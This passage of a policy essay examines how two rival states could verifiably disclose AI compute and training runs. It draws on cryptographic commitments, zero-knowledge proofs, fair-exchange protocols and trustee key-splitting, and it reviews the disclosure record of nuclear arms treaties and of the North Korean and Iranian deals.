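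Random visits test only the sites North Korea has declared. To check for omissions, the United States can use the escrow to challenge North Korea about a suspected site. It names the site's coordinates, which correspond to exactly one leaf, and North Korea proves what that leaf contains. If the leaf contains a site, the declaration covered it, and the two sides can plan an inspection for later. If the leaf is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. A state that expects such challenges has good reason to declare everything at the start.

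The challenge needs limits that the paper does not set. Every answer reveals whether one more square contains a site, so a state with unlimited challenges could reconstruct the whole map. Each challenge also reveals what the challenger's intelligence services suspect. If a leaf is empty, verification depends on whether the host lets the inspectors in.

States could repeat the commitment at regular intervals and include the hash of the previous one each time, which would bind them to their whole history of declarations. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) describes an earlier version of the scheme and argues that commitments made before a treaty would later let a state demonstrate a particular warhead's history. Committing before a treaty may be the most useful idea for AI. A and B could start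 committing to their chip inventories and usage logs now, at almost no cost and without agreeing on anything. If they signed an agreement in three years, each could open records it had committed to before knowing what the other would ask.

### What the escrow leaves to inspectors

Handing over the root would commit North Korea to one declaration, but on the day of the handover Washington could not read that declaration or tell from the root whether it was true. Philippe and colleagues are therefore generous in writing that the handover would fulfil the American demand for a comprehensive declaration. Inspectors would still have to establish that the declaration is true, and intelligence services that it is complete. The escrow does make lying harder, because a cheating state must choose its false entries before it knows which entries inspectors will check.

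Training runs are harder to check in this way than warheads. A stored warhead will still be there when its owner opens the leaf two years later, but a training run will be over. Unless A has kept logs and intermediate versions of the model, B's inspectors will find only chips running other work.

Unlike sites on a map, training runs also have no fixed place in a tree. If A numbers its runs from 1 to 4, B must see all four to find out whether the list includes a run it suspects. A better tree would have a leaf for every map square in every month, so that B could ask about one place in March and A would open one leaf. A one-minute grid over the contiguous United States has about 5.2 million points, so the tree would need some 63 million leaves a year, which an ordinary computer could handle.

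The escrow provides staged disclosure but not conditional release, because it does not oblige B to open anything in return. Philippe and colleagues expect the two sides to match each other's actions through negotiation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

B may need to know a fact about A's declaration without seeing any entry. For example, it may want to know whether A's four runs total less than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A zero-knowledge proof can show that such a statement is true without revealing anything else.

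In the 1980s, the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a simple protocol. Suppose A knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, which can be extremely difficult to work out for large maps. A wants to convince B that it has such a colouring without showing it, so the two repeat the following steps many times.

1. A swaps the three colours around at random, perhaps turning everything red to blue, blue to green and green to red.
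2. A makes a separate commitment to the colour of each region.
3. B picks one border on the map.
4. A opens the commitments for the two regions on either side, and B checks that their colours differ.

If A has a valid colouring, it passes every round. If not, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and B will eventually pick it. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating A has at most a 99% chance of passing one round, but only about a one in 500 million chance of passing 2,000.

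In each round, B sees only two different colours. Because A swaps the colours again every round, B cannot combine the rounds to work out the colouring. B could have written down random pairs of different colours without A's help, and they would have looked the same as the pairs A revealed. Cryptographers call a protocol zero knowledge when the verifier sees nothing that it could not have produced alone.

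A computer can translate any statement with an easily checked proof into a colouring problem, so the protocol is useful for more than maps. For example, A could use it to prove that the four sizes behind the root c62f add up to less than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Modern methods are far more efficient, and many need no questions from the verifier. But the proof covers only the numbers that A committed to, so it would work just as well if A had declared a run at a third of its true size. Researchers have tried to close this gap by tying such proofs to physical measurements of warheads and to the computation in a training run.

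### Why two states cannot swap secrets fairly on their own

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs deal with one side's honesty. Making each side's release depend on the other's is the fair-exchange problem, which computer scientists have studied mainly for online trade. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements in *Fair Exchange* (2003). First, if both parties follow the rules and their items match the descriptions, each gets the other's item. Second, the exchange always ends for a party that follows the rules. Third, if someone cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

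Two parties cannot meet all three by sending messages to each other. Neither can read the other's secret at the start, and both can at the end. Each message gives new information only to its recipient, so one party must be able to read the other's secret first. That party can then stop sending messages, leaving the other unable to read its secret. Encrypting the messages or dividing them up changes when this can happen but does not prevent it.

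Randomness does little to make an exchange of secrets fair. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that when two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages, one of them can always bias the result by stopping early, and that this bias shrinks no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. If the parties could swap secrets fairly, they could also toss a coin fairly, since each could secretly pick 0 or 1, swap, and call it heads if the two matched. Two parties therefore cannot make a perfectly fair swap by exchanging messages alone. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that fair exchange requires a trusted third party, and Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) showed that all the other participants must trust one participant in advance, even in a network where messages arrive on time.

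The parties also have to check what they receive. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out that someone who has promised an identity card might send today's weather forecast instead, and the honest party would find out only after giving up its own card. A third party can check both items before forwarding either, but if A writes the program that examines B's file, A could hide an instruction in it to send A the file and then report that the check had failed.

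### Ways round the impossibility

In the simplest arrangement, both states send everything to a third party, which checks the items and passes them on together. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) describes this as foolproof but extremely burdensome, because the third party takes part in every exchange. For rival states, the main drawback would be that the third party's staff would see every file.

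A and B can avoid a third party if they accept imperfect fairness. They exchange encrypted files and then release the keys one bit at a time. If B quits, A is at most one bit behind and can find the rest of B's key by trying every possibility. This takes A at most twice as long as B needs to find the rest of A's key. Pagnia and colleagues note that the method requires the two sides to have nearly equal computing power.

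Suppose the keys have 256 bits. After n rounds, 256 − n bits of each are still unknown, and a full search takes 2^(256−n) attempts. Suppose also that A can test 10^12 keys a second and B, with 1,000 times the computing power, can test 10^15. After round 185, 71 bits remain unknown, which leaves about 2.4 × 10^21 possible keys. If B quits at this point, it can try them all and read A's file within 27 days, while A would need up to 75 years to read B's. A could finish a search in 27 days only after ten more rounds, when 61 bits remained. In general, a state with r times the computing power is ahead by log₂ r bits, or about 10 bits when r is 1,000.

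A could insist that B stay ten bits ahead throughout, but A would have to know how much computing power B has, which is one of the things the disclosures are supposed to establish. Releasing a key in parts also protects a state less well than releasing the information itself in parts. The released bits of a key are useless to the other state until so few remain that it can find the rest by search, and then it can read the whole file.

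Extra chips matter less if the work cannot be shared among them. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a puzzle that requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time starting from the last result, so a thousand chips are no faster than one. Dan Boneh and Moni Naor used this idea in 2000 to make timed commitments, which the recipient can force open after a set amount of work. A and B could exchange commitments that would take centuries to force open, then halve that time in each round. If B quit, A would need at most about twice as long to force open B's secret as B would need to force open A's.

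B's advantage would then depend on the speed of its fastest chip instead of the number of its chips. Speed is also hard to predict. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialised hardware needed only about two months.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1998) keep the third party but call on it only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. Their protocol relies on verifiable encryption, which lets anyone check that a sealed copy contains the right item but lets only the third party open it (*Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments*, 2016). A sends B a sealed copy of its item. B checks the copy and sends its own item openly, and A then sends its item openly. If A doesn't, B takes the sealed copy and its own item to the third party, which opens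 the copy for B. If B never replies to the sealed copy, A asks the third party to cancel the exchange, and the third party will then refuse to open the copy. Either side can therefore force a prompt and fair end without the other's cooperation.

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* assumes a third party with enough leverage to make both sides complete the exchange. No institution has that much leverage over the United States and China. Leverage matters less if the third party holds a sealed copy of A's file, because it can open the copy whether or not A cooperates. The greater weakness is that no calculation can confirm that a sealed file accurately describes a training run. Verifiable encryption works well for digital signatures because a short calculation can confirm them. Pagnia and colleagues also describe protocols that cancel the payment if the goods are faulty, but these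 don't help once a state has read the other's file.

States that do not trust any one institution with the key could divide it among several, using a method Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each institution receives one other point on the line. Any two institutions can together draw the line and read off the key. A single institution learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. Using curves instead of straight lines makes it possible to require three or more institutions.

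Suppose states A and B each encrypt a file so that the same key opens both, and the key is split among five trustees so that any three can reconstruct it. One trustee comes from each state and three come from neutral countries. The trustees combine their shares only after both files have arrived. To read A's file secretly, B would have to control its own trustee and corrupt two neutral ones. Three trustees could block the release by refusing to take part, but then neither state could read the other's file. Zero-knowledge proofs could show the trustees that each file matches the root its owner published earlier, without revealing the file's contents.

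This design comes close to conditional release. It still depends on trust, as the impossibility results require, but in a majority of trustees instead of a single body. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) explores a similar division of the third party's role. The trustees would have to coordinate carefully, because they could be divided if some received a cancellation and others received a request to open. They could guarantee that both files opened, but not that the contents of either were true.

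### How long the secrets must last

A count of AI chips may be harmless in five years, when the chips are obsolete, but a data centre's work for an intelligence agency may stay sensitive for as long as the building stands. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and worries about rivals who "harvest now, decrypt later", storing encrypted files until they can break the encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already doing this.

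Commitments should keep secrets safe for longer than encrypted files, which contain the whole secret and could expose all of it if a future breakthrough defeated the encryption. A 256-bit root is far too short to contain a list of data centres, so an attacker could at most test guesses against it. If the random numbers are much longer than the hashes and the hash function works as intended, almost any guess will match the root when combined with some choice of random numbers, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not identify the true declaration.

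Binding needs to last only until A opens the commitment, but it can already be broken when A commits. If A secretly knew how to find collisions, it could prepare two declarations with the same hash and decide later which one to show. In 2017 researchers produced two PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, but cryptographers had expected such a collision for years.

Philippe and colleagues propose combining hash functions. Each state picks a function that it trusts, and the combination is secure if either function is. Writing the two hashes side by side would stop A from cheating, since a forged declaration would have to match both. But it would not protect A's secrets, because B could attack whichever function leaked more. Philippe and colleagues therefore use combiners that preserve every necessary property, including secrecy, as long as one of the functions has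 it. If doubts about the functions arose later, the states could commit again with new ones. That would restore binding, but B would still have the old hashes and could attack them to learn A's secrets.

The need for such precautions became clearer in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

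The companies do not name the algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST does not either. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that the weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use to agree on keys and sign messages. The guidance also flags pairing-based cryptography, which underlies some of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not say anyone has broken these algorithms. If Valsorda is right, states that used them for disclosure might face forged proofs and signatures, and rivals might be able to read encrypted files they had already copied. The examples Valsorda quotes do not include hash functions, but this is only weak reassurance because the passage concerns key exchange, signatures and certificates.

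Newer algorithms are not always safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affects systems in use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. However, switching protects future files but not those a rival has already stored.

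The December findings would trouble two rival states mainly because only one of them knows the details. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. Chinese negotiators would have reason to suspect that the United States could already break any algorithm it proposed, and American negotiators would suspect the same of a Chinese proposal. Using two hash functions, one chosen by each state, would largely address this suspicion, because each state would have to trust only its own choice. The states could similarly protect files by encrypting them twice, with a cipher and a separate key from each side.

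A and B would still have to choose between lasting secrecy and enforcement. A root can stay secret for decades, but B cannot use it to make A reveal anything. An encrypted file that trustees can open lets B enforce disclosure, but it is also what a rival would most want to copy and store. The states could reduce this risk by leaving the encrypted files in the trustees' vaults until release, and by limiting such exchanges to information that will be out of date within a few years.

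## The record of US-Soviet and US-Russian arms treaties

For more than three decades, the United States exchanged facts about nuclear forces with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia. The two sides relied on a fixed order of steps and on equal quotas, and each could stop if the other did. They used neither a trustee to hold the files nor cryptography to make one side's release depend on the other's.

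### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of early 1963 stalled partly over how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspected underground test. Seismometers could not always tell a test from an earthquake, so some tremors could be explained only by inspecting the site. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. If 50 tremors a year had remained unexplained and 5 of them had been secret tests, three randomly chosen visits would have had a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have had a 55% chance. If only one tremor had been a test, the chances would have been 6% and 14%.

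Inspectors would have used intelligence to choose better than that. Daley notes that the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so a compromise of five visits might not have produced a ban. He also describes an argument over cavity decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions in which this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheat would risk. American and Soviet scientists first measured explosions together at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

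The treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection, and the two countries later carried out more than a thousand of them. Negotiators did not finish a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

### The INF Treaty: lists first, then inspectors

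The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The negotiators put both countries' data into one memorandum attached to the treaty, so both governments signed both lists at the same time. The memorandum gave the number of missiles and launchers and the coordinates of their sites.

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and each side had 30 days to update its figures. Inspectors then had 60 days to visit the listed sites, apart from the missile factories, and compare what they found with the lists. Over three years the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the guidance system and the nuclear device from the warhead, so the inspectors saw the missile burned, crushed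 or blown up without seeing its most secret parts. Inspectors could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and eventually up to 10.

Each country also stationed up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's plants for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The Soviet monitors went to Magna in Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Monitors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they left the plant, so they did not need to see the production line. The Americans later installed an X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. An AI agreement could use the same method to count chips leaving a factory, but most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so the United States and China could not simply each offer one plant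 for monitoring.

Strictly speaking, the treaty did not make any disclosure conditional, and neither side could take back its list once it was in the memorandum. But the most intrusive steps came after each government had seen the other carry out the easier ones. Inspections gave good evidence that the declared missiles were real and had been destroyed, but weaker evidence that the lists were complete, since inspectors went only to declared sites. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held dozens of Soviet-made SS-23 missiles that the memorandum did not mention. Moscow replied that it had transferred them before the treaty and no longer owned them.

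The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, agrees that Russia cheated and suggests that it may have thought the military balance had turned against it since 1987. Resident monitors at Votkinsk might not have caught a missile made elsewhere, but the case is still a warning against letting inspections expire before the restrictions they are meant to check.

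### New START: many declarations and a few close looks

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) entered into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged full sets of data twice a year, with a serial number for each missile and bomber. Between exchanges they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, usually within five days. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications.

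Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight could be Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

1. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base.
2. After the team landed, its leader named the base, and the host stopped moving missiles and launchers there.
3. At the base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
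4. The inspectors picked one missile.
5. The host covered the warheads and let the inspectors view the front of the missile and count them.
6. Both sides signed a report of what the inspectors had found.

The host had to declare a number of warheads for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would pick. The cryptographic escrow for North Korea rests on the same idea, but these inspections used paper and a locked gate instead of cryptography. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared. One inspection would have a 10% chance of finding a false number, and ten inspections in a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. A government that cheated on a large scale could therefore expect to be caught, but one that hid a single extra warhead would probably escape detection.

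The two sides argued about leakage down to the centimetre. The treaty's implementing body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, published the agreements it reached, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). A 2014 agreement concerns the cover that the United States placed over the warheads of its Trident II submarine missile. American staff had to measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice while Russian inspectors watched. The average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark based on a 2005 demonstration, presumably so that nothing extra could fit under the cover.

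Another agreement, from 2017, covers the radiation detectors that inspectors used to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The host could have a detector removed from the country if it proved able to measure anything except neutrons. Gamma rays would have revealed much more about a warhead's materials, so inspectors used detectors that were deliberately less capable than the ones their laboratories could have supplied. Each side could also seal the equipment cases.

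New START replaced the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was signed in 1991 and expired in 2009. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START had nine types of inspection and New START had only two. START also assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many the missile carried. In July 2009 the United States therefore declared more than 5,900 deployed warheads, over twice the actual number, which the Pentagon put below 2,200. A compute threshold could cause similar overcounting if states had to report each data centre's theoretical capacity instead of the computation its chips actually performed.

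The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the treaty's verification system as less costly and complex than START's. The new system yielded more accurate warhead counts because the host disclosed more at each visit. But the two countries had by then inspected each other for two decades, and they probably could not have started with this system. They also exchanged data every six months, with notifications in between. That was fast enough for missiles, which take years to build in large numbers, but it would be far too slow for an AI training run that lasts a month.

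### Missile telemetry, the closest case to conditional release

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. A rival can also use this data, called telemetry, to work out how heavy a payload the missile could carry. Both superpowers intercepted each other's telemetry with ships and listening stations.

The SALT I agreements of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and from deliberately concealing what the other side needed to observe with that equipment. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, allowed the two sides to encrypt telemetry except where that impeded verification. This rule was hard to enforce because the United States could not say which missing measurements it needed without revealing which ones it could intercept. The Reagan administration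 accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much but would not tell Moscow which measurements it needed.

START settled the dispute by banning telemetry encryption on nearly all test flights and requiring each side to hand over its recordings. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* let a country supply original tapes or copies, but the reels had to fit the playback machines that country had provided. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START used telemetry to monitor the development of new missiles. New START did not limit new types, so it required less telemetry, and the two countries agreed to exchange recordings of up to five launches each per year.

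In this later exchange, each side shared telemetry from the same number of launches. Under the telemetry annex published by the United States Government, a country that might share a launch's telemetry had to announce the radio frequencies beforehand and broadcast without encryption. It could conceal the telemetry of any other launch however it liked. The following year, the two delegations to the commission decided how many launches to exchange. They then had 60 days to exchange recordings "simultaneously" through diplomatic channels. If a recording was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and the sender had to explain the fault or supply a better recording. Each side could also buy the other's playback equipment and send up to 14 people for training.

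The recordings came with interpretive data, a guide to which bits in the stream represented which measurement. Disclosure therefore came in two stages. The other side's listening stations could pick up the open broadcast on launch day, before anyone had agreed to exchange anything, but they would have to guess what much of it meant until they received the guide in the exchange. A and B could similarly publish coded usage logs and trade the explanations later, although skilled analysts often worked out unlabelled telemetry and might do the same with logs.

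The sides left out the most sensitive part of the flight. The Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed in 2012 that the recording would run from first-stage ignition until the missile gave the command to release its payload section or the first other object it carried, and data from the warheads' re-entry vehicles stayed secret.

In practice the two countries exchanged very little telemetry. Each year from 2012 to 2019, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set the number at one launch per side. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that this made telemetry almost worthless even as a gesture of openness, and blamed American negotiators for giving in to Russia. Russia was also testing new missiles while the United States mostly tested old ones, so an equal exchange could teach the United States more than it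 taught Russia. This may be another reason the number stayed low.

The exchange of launch recordings came closest of all the treaty procedures to conditional release, because neither side had to hand over a recording until both had agreed on the same number. A diplomat could still have handed over a blank disc. The safeguards were the small size of each exchange and the prospect of another the next year, as in the formal models of disclosure in instalments. The recipient could also compare a recording with its own intercepts, which made forgery risky. The exchange was weaker on completeness and speed, since each side chose which launches to make available and the other might wait a long time for the recordings. After the commission moved its deadline in 2015, a country could launch a missile in January and hand over the recording 17 months later, by which age an AI model would already be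 some way behind the leading ones.

### Open Skies: as many flights as you accept

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Each state had to accept a set number of flights a year, called its passive quota, and could make no more than that number itself. The United States had a passive quota of 42, but in the first three years it had to accept only three-quarters of that, or 31. For 2005, the only flights requested over the United States were two by Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota.

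The right to fly was reciprocal, so a state that wanted many flights had to accept as many over its own territory. The treaty also controlled leakage well. Members inspected each aircraft and its sensors before a flight and limited the images to a resolution of 30 centimetres. Every member could buy copies of the images, so the host could find out exactly what its visitors had photographed. This gave the host part of what Daley wants for AI monitoring, though the host could not control what the visitors inferred from the images.

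Equal flights were worth less to the United States, which had excellent satellites, than to members that had none. Russia limited flights over its territory of Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and the United States retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii. In 2019 Russia refused a flight over a military exercise. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations.

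Russia then left too, in 2021, partly because the remaining members, many of them US allies, could not guarantee that they would keep their images from the United States. The United States would have been able to observe Russia without letting Russia observe it in return. An AI agreement with several members would face the same problem if one member left and its allies stayed.

### Withholding data in return

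Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he made Russia's return depend on an end to American support for Ukraine, and that he wanted France and Britain included in future talks.

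The United States responded in stages. In March it withheld its twice-yearly data. In May it tried a conciliatory step of the kind Osgood recommended, publishing its own total of 1,419 deployed warheads and calling on Russia to do the same, but Russia did not. In June the United States stopped most notifications, refused to supply telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It called the March and June steps countermeasures. Under international law, a state may suspend an obligation to press another state to resume its own, provided the response is proportionate and reversible. The United States offered to reverse these steps if Russia resumed its obligations.

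Withholding data kept Russia from receiving American information without providing its own, but it did not bring Russia back. Moscow had left over the war in Ukraine, which mattered far more to it than losing data about American missiles. Both governments said they would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These notices put little burden on the sender and help both sides avoid false alarms, so neither government had much reason to withhold them as leverage.

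New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied and wanted a new treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Russia's restraint therefore depends on US restraint, but this arrangement gives neither side a declaration to check.

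Six months after the expiry, an article in the newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), quoted a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no sense in new initiatives. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

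On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), gives the promise one sentence and mentions neither data nor inspections. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable. In one small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual refusal to negotiate before the other two make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

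### Equal arsenals and good satellites

The parties to these treaties had independent sources of information that the parties to an AI agreement may lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) says that the United States and Russia collected most of the information they needed with their own satellites and other equipment, and supplemented it with data exchanges and inspections. Each government could therefore check the other's declarations about missile silos against photographs, and could continue some monitoring if the other stopped sharing data.

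The years after 2023 show roughly what cooperation had added to verification. In early 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but was confident there had been no large breach. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors had counted. Satellites would help less with an AI agreement, because they can find a large data centre but most of what the agreement would restrict happens inside it.

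A small breach also mattered less than a hidden AI training run might. A country with 1,550 warheads could still retaliate if its rival secretly deployed another hundred, so both sides could tolerate some doubt. Because the two arsenals were roughly equal, equal quotas gave each side information of similar value, at least until new Russian missiles or better American satellites upset the balance. Perkovich argues that this arrangement no longer suits even nuclear arms control, because the United States now wants forces that can deter Russia and China at the same time, and neither country will readily accept that as parity. If A leads B in AI, they would face this problem from the start.

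It is also hard to say how much of the cooperation the procedures caused. The INF Treaty and START came as the Cold War was ending, and New START came during a brief improvement in relations with Russia. Critics used to say that states can agree on arms control only when they no longer need it. Perkovich replies that restraint and better relations encourage each other. This is plausible, but a handful of treaties between two countries is too little evidence to settle the matter. The treaties also did not require either side to reveal how it designed its warheads, which is the nearest equivalent to revealing how it trains its AI.

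## The record of step-for-step nuclear deals and outside inspectorates

Washington and Moscow exchanged missile data, while North Korea and Iran traded information about their nuclear programmes for fuel, reactors and sanctions relief. Many other countries report on their nuclear and chemical industries to an international inspectorate instead of to a rival. A and B might need to trade information for other benefits, or report to an inspectorate, if A's AI secrets were worth more than B's or if neither would admit the other's inspectors.

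### North Korea postpones the hardest disclosure

In 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material to the IAEA for the first time. It said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples and measured their americium, which builds up in plutonium at a known rate after separation. The amounts pointed to several separations in different years. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections.

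The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, left this dispute for later and set out the following order.

1. North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants and the reactors it was building, and IAEA inspectors would watch them.
2. The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, and a consortium would start building two reactors less suited to making bomb material.
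3. Once the consortium had built a significant part of the project, North Korea would let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made.
4. Only then would the consortium deliver the key nuclear components.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete.

Under the third and fourth steps, North Korea would not get working reactors if its account of its plutonium was false, but it could keep its secret until the reactors were well under way. The consortium poured the first concrete only in August 2002, when it should have been close to finishing. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Oil shipments stopped in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The plutonium freeze had held for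 eight years under continuous observation, with little leakage, but nobody had checked the 1992 declaration.

### "Action for action"

In September 2005 North Korea promised the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea that it would give up nuclear weapons. The six governments agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". But the US Treasury had just accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the bank froze about $25 million. North Korea soon abandoned the talks and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

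Two agreements in 2007 divided the bargain into smaller steps. North Korea shut its plants at Yongbyon, readmitted inspectors and received 50,000 tonnes of oil. It was then to disable the plants and deliver a complete declaration of its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return, it would receive another 950,000 tonnes of oil, or aid of equal value, and the United States would remove it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism.

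North Korea delivered the declaration in June 2008, six months late. It reportedly put the country's separated plutonium at just under 40 kilograms. Uranium enrichment and North Korean help with a reactor in Syria appeared only in a separate confidential document, in which North Korea acknowledged US concerns about them. North Korea had also handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon, and American scientists reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper.

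North Korea had handed over its declaration before the governments agreed how to check it. The United States wanted samples and access to undeclared sites. North Korea offered visits to Yongbyon, documents and interviews, and compared the American demand to a house search like the ones in Iraq. When the United States withheld its side of the bargain, North Korea stopped disabling the plants. In October 2008 the United States took North Korea off its terrorism list, based on a partly oral understanding that included sampling. A month later North Korea denied having agreed to sampling, and the talks collapsed in December. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

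Moving in small steps limited each side's losses. North Korea had completed 8 of 11 disabling measures and received about three-quarters of the promised oil. But its declaration was incomplete, and proof of this came two years too late to affect the bargain. The cryptographic escrow later proposed for North Korea could have locked in the declaration's contents early, but it could not have given anyone the right to take samples. A and B should agree how to check a declaration before either delivers one.

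### Iran's deal: relief on the inspectors' word

Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, linked the two sides' actions more tightly. *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the order of steps. On Adoption Day, the European Union was to pass a regulation ending its nuclear-related economic sanctions and the United States was to issue waivers, but neither would take effect yet. Iran would then limit its enrichment, reduce its uranium stock and fill the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete. Sanctions relief would begin on Implementation Day, at the same time as the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, the agency's report of 16 January 2016 triggered the American, European and UN relief.

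Of all these deals, this came closest to conditional release. The relief was already in legal form, so Iran did not have to act first and then wait for foreign legislators. A third party decided when the condition was met. However, Iran's side of the deal was harder to reverse, because it could not remove the concrete from the vessel, whereas a president can withdraw a waiver in a day.

Part of the deal also worked like the small swaps in the formal models. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* reproduces a clause on fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. If Iran found no commercial supplier, the powers would send uranium enriched to 19.75% in batches of about 5 kilograms. They would send the next batch only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had processed the last one, so they would never have more than about 5 kilograms at risk.

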